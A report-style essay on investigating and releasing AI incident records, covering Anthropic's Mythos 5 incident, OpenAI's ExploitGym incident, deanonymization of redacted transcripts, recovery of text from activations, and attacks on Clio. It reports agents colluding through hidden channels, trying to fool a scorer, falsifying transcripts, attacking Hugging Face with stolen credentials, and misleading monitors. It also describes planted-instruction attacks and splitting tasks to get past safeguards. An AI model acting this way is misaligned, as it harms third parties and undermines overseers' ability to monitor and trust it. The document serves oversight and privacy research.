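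A checkpoint from the middle of training also helped Anthropic investigate the cause. Mythos 5's final training had left out some tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, for example by admitting that a task is impossible. To test whether this mattered, staff resumed training from that checkpoint with more of these tasks. They then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The median was 6 for the midpoint checkpoint, 4 for the released Mythos 5 and 2 for the version trained on more of these tasks. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake, though the test used only 12 simulated scenarios and Anthropic found no single root cause. It could not have run the comparison without the midpoint checkpoint.

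Staff also used the transcripts to test whether existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews internal activity after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not. The model's claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitor. OpenAI's test with GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar result. But the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had eventually written about the harm it was doing. An archive should therefore store reasoning and actions in separate fields, so that a reviewer can search with either one hidden.

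### One public transcript

In July Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos 5 run, which it considers the most serious case. The September assessment came with a public copy. Anthropic withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked, and said it would work towards releasing them.

With the published transcript, outsiders can check Anthropic's quotations against their context and count how often the model dismissed evidence. They can also show the tool results to other models, as Anthropic did with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Most cannot repeat the reruns, because they have no access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards. Even someone with the checkpoint could not use the public copy to reproduce the original activations exactly after the first redaction, because a model's activations at any point depend on all the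 text before it.

Redacting the transcripts of the Opus 4.7 runs might remove information outsiders need to judge the agent's mistake. The agent confused a fictional company with a real one because their names were nearly identical. Readers who cannot see the names cannot tell how reasonable the confusion was, but publishing the names would identify a company whose user records the agent had downloaded. Giving an independent investigator full access under a confidentiality agreement seems better than publishing those transcripts.

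### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident was far larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents attack software through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

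Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI first agreed to two days on its premises and then invited them back twice, for six days in total between 29 July and 16 August. The main terms were:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May were out of scope, and so was the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.
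- It addressed seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed.
- The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems. They had to ask for data, and OpenAI decided what to provide.
- OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, where the private version of the report had more than a hundred.
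- The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

The report opens by stating that OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This helps readers, who could not otherwise tell a harmless deletion from a serious one. The authors also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

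Six days is very short for this kind of work. METR itself thinks that a full investigation, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. (Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to longer arrangements with embedded evaluators.)

### Testing whether the records were complete

The researchers received about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This is a natural way to start, but it can miss agents that organised the work without carrying out those steps.

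Wijk and colleagues tested the transcripts for gaps by comparing them with a copy of the agents' message board, which came from a different system. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of activity.

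For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. This time it selected every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the board's location. The researchers could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and link six more to an agent in the set. They could not link the remaining message, a result consistent with the set covering anywhere from about 95% to nearly 100% of all messages.

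The additional transcripts changed the findings. The researchers could not piece together the agents' large joint projects until the third visit, when they also learned that agents had successfully falsified some of the records. If OpenAI had stopped after the planned two days, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the activity, although its authors had said in their drafts that they were unsure how complete the data was.

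The test worked because two separate systems had recorded the same events. If a developer keeps only transcripts, an investigator has nothing to compare them with.

Some gaps remained in the records. When an agent's computing environment reset, the most recent part of its transcript disappeared, and the researchers estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the activity. Other transcripts stopped early. In one case, a program that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

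The transcripts also lacked a time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times within its limits on time and computing power, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. A timestamp takes eight bytes, so timestamping every action in a 2,000-action run would take about 16 KB.

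### Falsified records

News reports said the agents tampered with 7% of transcripts, and METR's report confirms this. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts out of about 1,300 (7.4%) in which the record of a tool call did not match what had happened. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher because their AI classifiers missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

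The cases they found were small and obvious tests. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, and their reasoning was about deceiving that scorer, not people. The researchers looked for more ambitious falsification and found none. They acknowledge that a very successful attempt might leave nothing to find, but argue that they would then also expect to see some moderately sophisticated cases. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the agents not having improved suddenly.

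Agents also tried to edit or delete records of their earlier actions. They often changed the log files they could reach inside their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts that the researchers read, because OpenAI's systems recorded those through a separate channel that the agents apparently never accessed during the period under investigation.

The copy of the message board was less secure. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that held the board, and OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. The agents could probably have changed the evidence for at least a day. Wijk and colleagues think they probably did not, but cannot rule it out.

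Developers can avoid the second problem by continuously copying records to storage where the agents' machines can add entries but not change or remove them. Such storage would not solve the first problem, because if a false tool result reaches the recorder, the protected copy will contain it too. Detecting it requires an independent record of the same event, such as a network log.

### AI analysts

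Many of the 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long, and three people could not read them all in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Rate limits mattered even when machines read the transcripts. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, the whole set would total 6.5 billion. At OpenAI's original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, one pass would take 2.7 hours and twelve passes about 33 hours. OpenAI eventually raised the limit to 400 million, which would cut the twelve passes to just over three hours. An access agreement that grants every transcript but little computing power could be close to useless.

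The analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They were also credulous and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst that wrote this up did not make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the write-up and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

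About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as the analysts. The researchers saw no sign that the analysts lied to protect other agents, but are not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model as a second reader would reduce this risk, if the terms allow confidential transcripts to be sent to it. The most direct check is still for a person to read the passage an analyst cites in the original transcript, which requires keeping the transcript after the analysis is finished.

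### The locked model

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release. Wijk and colleagues could not use this model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred research on it, including by its own researchers.

Without access to the model, the researchers could use almost none of Anthropic's methods except reading transcripts. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in. The researchers could count such statements, but they could not edit a transcript to test whether a clear instruction from a person would have stopped the agent. They also could not examine activations for signs that an agent's reasoning was insincere. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the researchers would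 have had no good way to find out without the model.

OpenAI had a strong reason to be careful with a model that had taken part in a break-in and helped compromise OpenAI's own systems. Encrypting the model was much better than deleting it, since OpenAI could presumably still unlock it for a later investigation. But most of an investigation doesn't require the model to take real actions. Investigators can recompute activations without tools, and they can rerun the model on a machine with no outside connection, using invented tool results as Anthropic did. A policy for dangerous models could allow only these two uses and require two people to unlock the checkpoint.

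### Incidents that nobody can look up

Case reports cannot show how common such incidents are. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts does not give a useful rate, because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model had little chance to attack anyone outside. Anthropic tried to estimate rates by simulating the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. However, an AI auditor was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour in that test, and models that concluded nothing was real were correct.

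The known cases are also a biased sample, because each comes from a developer that kept its transcripts, searched them and published what it found. If Anthropic had deleted its January transcripts, it would have reported three incidents in September and had no reason to suspect a fourth. When a customer has zero data retention, the provider has no transcripts to search. Unless the customer kept logs or the victim noticed, the only evidence would be any traces the agent happened to leave on the public web.

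Statements that a search found nothing have the same weakness. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. This is useful, but Anthropic's first scan was also done in good faith and still missed an incident. A developer or evaluator that reports a clean search should say which period its archive covers, which runs it lacks, and whether the search could find an incident planted in it as a test.

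## Experiments on recovering personal information from released records

Before developers publish conversations or share them with researchers, they usually remove names, email addresses and similar details. In experiments from 2026, language models with web search still identified many of the people behind such text, often for a few dollars or less per person. Other researchers have recovered exact text from a model's activations, so a developer can't protect users by sharing activations instead. Summaries and counts are safer to release, but they hide the rare events that safety researchers most want to see.

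### Why a conversation without names can identify someone

Details that each fit many people can identify one person when combined. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans. Over an 80-year range there are about 58,000 combinations of gender and birth date, so in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents, most people have a combination that no one else there shares.

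In 2006 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. Their method needed data already arranged in a table. Language models can now do the same with ordinary conversations by reading them, picking out the useful details and searching for a match. Previously a person had to do this work, and it was rarely worth the effort.

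Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help with a letter and mentions working as a school librarian, moving from Leeds to Cork, and self-publishing a book about canals. A filter for names and places would remove Leeds and Cork but leave the user's job and the subject of the book, which may be enough to identify the user with a search engine.

### The scientists in Anthropic's interview dataset

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI. The interviewer began its conversations with the 125 scientists in the group by asking about a recent research project, so their transcripts contain many specific details.

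In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for the publications. The agent found the publications for six of the 24 interviews. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to a short list.

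*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) report attempts by two other teams to recover personal information from the same dataset.

| Study | Interviews attempted | Apparent matches |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned publications | 6 (25%) |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%), plus 2 that looked wrong |
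| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) |

The success rate depends heavily on whom the researchers count. The six scientists Li matched are 25% of those who mentioned publications but only 5% of all the scientists. None of the teams had the participants' real names to check against. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs, which removes most random guesses but not mistakes the model repeats.

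Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included an assurance that nothing people shared would be personally attributed to them. Some participants also criticised colleagues, who had not given any consent. Anthropic says it may share data from interviews completed after 23 March 2026 with selected third parties, such as researchers or journalists, consistent with the choices participants make during the session.

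A published dataset also becomes less anonymous over time. Some of the scientists described papers that were still under review, and once those papers appear, an agent can find them. Nobody can take back the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Linking accounts at larger scale

Lermen and colleagues tested whether an agent with web search could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. The users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the agent's answers. After the researchers removed names, handles and links from the profiles, the agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Running the agent cost $1 to $4 per profile.

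They also built a cheaper pipeline for searching large collections. One model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, software finds the most similar candidates, and stronger models compare the best few and give each match a confidence score. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its matches were right, the pipeline found the correct account for 45.1% of the profiles, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method.

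These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical user, because people who link their accounts publicly tend to be less careful about anonymity. The authors argue that the rate of wrong guesses should apply to typical users better than the success rate does.

People who have written more are also easier to identify. In a test with film fans on Reddit, the pipeline matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. A developer that releases chat logs can therefore reduce the risk considerably by removing the links between each user's conversations. But researchers need those links to study whether a chatbot made someone's delusions worse over several months.

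### What redaction achieves

To test how well redaction works, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best attackers each identified 47% to 48% of them. Three openly downloadable models identified 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Running an analyst's model on an offline machine therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

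The researchers then tried several defences on 143 of the interviews. The table shows the average over 12 attackers. The starting rate is high because the researchers chose only interviews that at least one attacker had already identified.

| Change to the interview | Share of characters changed | Interviews identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
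| Mask them and paraphrase the rest | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking is the standard method, but at least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the interviews after masking. Adding false details worked much better on average, though several attackers noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors.

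The more effective defences also make records less useful for research. A researcher checking medical advice can't use a transcript with a false diagnosis, and one studying how users use conversation to get around a model's safeguards needs the original wording. Removing the passages that identify a person may also remove the details that explain the model's answer.

The risk varies a lot between people. Counting only confident guesses, the attackers identified 51% of professors on average and 6% of actors, probably because universities publish so much about their staff. A wrong guess can also do harm. When an attacker had the right name in its search results but didn't choose it, it usually named another real person, who would be publicly tied to a conversation they never had.

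### Recovering text from activations

Someone with a model's activations and checkpoint can often recover the tokens, just as anyone with the exact tokens and the checkpoint can compute the activations. A developer might consider sharing activations in place of text because they look like meaningless numbers and may be all an auditor's probe needs, but doing so can still reveal the text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the usual design of language model, different inputs almost certainly give different activations. Write r(s; θ) for the last layer's activations at the final token of an input s, in a model with weights θ. For any two inputs s and s′ up to the model's maximum length, the theorem is:

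if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability 1

The probability refers to the random weights with which training begins. The proof has three parts:

1. Take two different inputs and treat the distance between their activations as a function of the weights. Because the model's components are smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of them, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A random point on the sheet has no chance of landing exactly on the curve.
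2. Construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. This rules out the first possibility.
3. Show that ordinary training steps stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot squash a whole region of it onto the thin set.

The theorem shows only that the text is recoverable in principle. To recover it in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues use the fact that the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Their algorithm, SIPIT, tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the activations recorded there. It keeps that token and repeats the search for each later position in order.

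Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token texts. Searching one token at a time reduces this to at most 1.3 million attempts. SIPIT also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and on this model it tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

| Model | Prompts | Recovered exactly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 of 20 tokens | All | 28 seconds |
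| Mistral 7B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 of 10 tokens | All | 112 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weights rounded to 4 bits | 50 of 10 tokens | All | 549 seconds |

A tenth of the GPT-2 prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't rely on guessing plausible English and should work equally well on a password.

The attacker needs the model's weights to test candidates, and the activations at every position in one layer. Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient method that works from the final position alone. If the model is openly downloadable, anyone who receives the activations can get the weights. If the model is closed, staff, embedded evaluators with access to the weights, and anyone who has stolen the weights could run this attack, but an outside researcher who receives only activations could not. However, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes another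 approach, which trains a model to translate activations into text. The training requires pairs of text and activations, which a researcher could presumably collect by submitting their own text.

At 55 seconds per token, recovering a 100,000-token transcript from Llama 3.1 would take about 64 days on one chip. This delay offers little protection, because the secret may be near the beginning and an attacker could use a language model to suggest likely next words.

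### Earlier work and later limits

Earlier attacks of this kind targeted embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole passage, and search software uses it to find related documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method that guesses the text, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the target and corrects the guess. According to *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), the method's best setting recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly.

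The embedding result matters for audits because the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies used activations averaged over a whole reply. SIPIT can't recover text from an average. But an average, like an embedding, is one list of numbers for a whole passage, so nobody should assume it is anonymous.

The 2025 proof treats a model's numbers as infinitely precise, and later work has added some limits to it. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with rounded activations. No two inputs produced the same activations at full precision or at 8 bits, but a few did at 4 bits. In the hardest cases, the activations of different inputs were closer together for longer texts.

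Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method on GPT-2. At its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, though it was far slower than SIPIT. Most of its errors were on common words such as prepositions. It recovered content words almost perfectly, which is worse for privacy because names and diagnoses are content words.

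Adding random noise to the activations is an obvious defence. Nikolaou and colleagues show that SIPIT still works if the noise at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) notes that existing defences of this kind can reduce accuracy but offer no guarantees. Enough noise to stop the search might also make the auditor's probe unreliable.

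Word probabilities have the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to a model's full output probabilities. Charnock and colleagues would partly release these probabilities at AL2, a level below full activations. The sensible rule is to give activations and full probabilities the same protection as the text they were computed from.

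### Summaries and minimum group sizes

Instead of individual records, a developer can release descriptions of groups. The best-documented system for this is Anthropic's Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user is working on. Its instructions tell it to leave out identifying details.
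2. Software sorts similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50.
4. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model rates the privacy of each description from 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, design studies that ran on about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only the clusters and counts. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that mistakes are hard to catch in this arrangement because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic.

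Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question asks what went wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing". The cluster descriptions then tend to exaggerate the fault, so a correct answer without hedging may be described as "overconfidence". Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to check a scanner against human labels, but the outside groups could not do that on the real data. Anthropic warns against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

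A minimum group size can also fail to hide a small category, because readers can work out its size by subtraction. If a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as showing low frustration and 29% as medium, the suppressed category must contain the one remaining conversation. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation.

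Anthropic hired a team at Imperial College London to attack the clusters before it published them. In two weeks the team could not identify any users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept distinctive phrases from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more small groups.

### An attack with planted conversations

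The Imperial team worked from finished clusters. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an attacker who can also add conversations to the data. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 public chats and added artificial medical conversations as targets. The attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease.

The attacker plants 49 nearly identical chats that mention the known facts, so that they cluster with the target's chat and bring the cluster to the minimum of 50. The planted chats also contain instructions for the models inside Clio to include the disease in the description.

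A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22 of the 100 targets. The attack was right for 34 when Clio used Claude models, or 39 when another model interpreted the descriptions. It was right for 81 when Clio used Qwen models. A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when it found the disease in a description. Against the Claude models, it made 17 guesses, all correct.

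In a test where the attacker knew five symptoms, the model used for Clio's privacy check rejected none of the 163 descriptions that revealed a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top privacy score. The model's explanations were that the descriptions contained no names and that age, gender and common illnesses were general information.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards, the planted chats would have to be selected by random sampling, and staff review the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could learn the study's design in advance. Anthropic's threat model covers malicious researchers and planted chats separately, but not a researcher who also plants chats.

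Random sampling seems to be Anthropic's best argument. If a study uses one conversation in 100, the attacker would need to plant about 5,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still be missing 99% of the time. The attack also succeeded less often as the data grew, exposing only 2% of targets with 100,000 chats and Claude models. The danger is greater in a study of a small product, where the sample may include nearly every user.

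According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying usage sorts chats into fixed categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Fixed categories make it harder for a planted instruction to work, but they can't reveal a kind of behaviour that nobody thought to list. Annamalai and colleagues describe a possible attack on this system but did not test it.

### Differential privacy

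The protections in Clio depend on models following instructions. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead, by adding carefully measured randomness to the results. Take two collections of records, D and D′, that differ in one conversation. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives a stronger guarantee. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one conversation can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. This limit holds regardless of what the attacker already knows or how many other conversations the attacker has planted. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that allows a tiny probability of failure, δ.

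The usual method for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and has a sharp peak there. One conversation changes a count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε = 2 and a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8.

| True count | Standard deviation as a share of the count | Range that contains 95% of released values |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9,994 to 10,006 |
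| 3 | 94% | −3 to 9 |

The noise has no practical effect on the first count but makes the second useless. A true count of 3 comes out as zero or less 11% of the time, and a true count of zero comes out as 3 or more just as often.

In practice the noise often has to be larger, because the calculation covers only one conversation and a person may have many. To hide everything about a user with up to 20 conversations, the scale must rise to 40 and the standard deviation to about 57. Repeated questions also require more noise, because each answer reveals a little more. If ten questions share a total ε of 0.5 equally, the standard deviation for each is about 28. This limits anyone who keeps records for re-analysis, since each new question must either share the same total ε or weaken the guarantee.

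*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google applied Urania, a system of this kind, to requests for its image generator. Urania resembles Clio, but according to *SHIP* (2026), which presents a later system, Urania releases noisy cluster counts and picks each cluster's keywords through a noisy tally. A model writes the summary from those keywords. This method suits image trends because many people take part in them.

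Annamalai and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, also ran their attack on Urania. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident guesses were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% for Clio. With ε = 50, the range was 58% to 100%. Both ε values are far too high for a meaningful guarantee (e²⁵ is about 72 billion), so the noise helped more than the theory ensures. The researchers add that even weak settings make Urania's results noticeably less useful, for example by covering fewer topics.

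### Why aggregation hides rare events

Suppose a chatbot has told three users out of 250,000 to stop taking a prescribed medicine, which a safety researcher would want to know. With a minimum group size of 50, Clio would drop these conversations or merge them into a larger cluster about health, whose description might not mention the problem. With differential privacy at ε = 0.5, the researcher could not tell three cases from none.

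More data can solve part of this problem. At the same rate, 25 million conversations would contain 300 cases, which is enough to form a cluster, and noise of 2.8 would hardly matter. A large archive can therefore reveal rare behaviour if there are enough cases. It doesn't help with events that happen only a few times, such as the six runs behind Anthropic's July incidents, which are far below Clio's example minimum of 50.

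Better software won't remove this conflict, because differential privacy works by making it hard to tell whether any one conversation is in the data. Unusual conversations are also the easiest to trace to a person. Computing the count inside a secure enclave would protect the conversations during the analysis, but releasing a count of three would reveal just as much.

Most evaluation transcripts contain little personal information, so developers seldom need to aggregate them to protect privacy. Counts and clusters can show what is common in user conversations. Rare cases have to be read individually, and the experiments with redacted text suggest that a few approved readers should do this on the developer's machines, with a log of what each reader opens.

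## Dangerous and commercially secret content in records

Even after personal information is removed, a transcript may still teach someone a dangerous skill, reveal a weakness in a model's safeguards, or help a rival copy the model. Policies often treat all three as "sensitive content", although each calls for different handling. Rivals have tried to copy models from their outputs on a large scale, but there seems to be no documented case of anyone using a published safety record to build a weapon.

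### Three harms from one transcript

In the hypothetical case of the agent that wrote a working exploit on a practice network, the exploit code could help a criminal. If the agent refused at first and a tester persuaded it, the tester's wording shows other people how to do the same. The agent's chain of thought, together with thousands of others, could help train a rival model. Deleting the exploit code would remove only the first of these risks.

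| Harm | Content that causes it | Safer substitute | When the danger passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone learns a dangerous skill | Laboratory protocols, working exploits | Scores, comparisons with experts, redacted examples | For an exploit, when most users have installed a fix. For a protocol, perhaps never |
| Someone gets around safeguards | Prompts that worked, cases a monitor missed | Success rates, the general type of weakness | When the developer has fixed the weakness |
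| A rival copies the model | Chains of thought in bulk, full word probabilities | Summaries, short quotations | When openly downloadable models are as good |

Hurel and colleagues also list safety bypass, capability reconstruction and model theft as separate risks, and treat weaponisation as a possible result of them.

The same content can be both dangerous and commercially secret. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found hazardous information in models' hidden reasoning even when the visible answer was a safe refusal. Anyone who releases transcripts of refused requests therefore needs to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

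### What evaluators publish about biological risk

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Among other things, it asks developers for details that mostly would not help anyone make a weapon: the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, how human experts performed, and what score would suggest that a model has or lacks a worrying capability.

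The standard also calls for a sample question and answer, which is riskier. In McCaslin and colleagues' redacted sample, the question asks for a protocol to modify a pathogen but names neither the pathogen nor the modification. Notes in the answer replace the dangerous parts and give their approximate length, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. These notes, along with the question's stated difficulty relative to the rest of the test, let a reader judge how demanding the task is without learning how to do it.

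When a developer can't safely publish a detail, it can show the detail to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. STREAM does not penalise the omission in that case.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. None of the three reports contained a sample question or full details of how testers tried to get the best performance from the model.

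Some of the missing information was harmless. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required them to pick every correct choice. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had apparently hidden a real improvement. OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might do this without revealing any virology.

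More recent reports give figures about dangerous work without including the work itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's November 2026 system card, which describes a new model's tests and risks. In one exercise, expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a project involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz complains that it is unclear what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's next risk threshold. STREAM asks for this information, and publishing it does not seem hazardous.

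Evaluators also withhold material to protect their tests. SecureBio withholds the answers and scoring details for its private tests and reports only summary statistics, so that developers cannot tune a model to particular tasks. It separately withholds hazardous biological information, which it identifies from a list of material that models should refuse to provide or by consulting outside experts. A report should include the reason for each redaction, so that answer keys can be made public once a test is retired without also releasing dangerous protocols.

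### What evaluators publish about cyber risk and safeguards

Evaluators can be more open about cyber risk when they test models on publicly known flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested the model on 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. It rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A list of the flaws it found would give attackers little new information, although working exploits could still endanger anyone who hasn't installed the fixes.

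New bugs are harder to discuss. Anthropic also cites a security firm's finding that every other frontier model the firm tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. The article does not name the firm, so readers cannot ask it for the evidence. The omission may be justified, since some of the bugs could still be unfixed.

Claims about safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of the same model, blocks about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, and says the safeguards are just as robust. A list of harmful requests that got past them would help outsiders check the claim about robustness, but it would also be a guide to misusing the model.

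The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the developer about a flaw first and publish after a fix. Panfilov and colleagues did this with their method for recovering hidden reasoning. By the time their paper appeared, they could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. A transcript that shows a weak safeguard may therefore need to be withheld only temporarily. A policy should set a date for reviewing the redaction, or it may become permanent.

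### The Hugging Face attack, reconstructed from public traces

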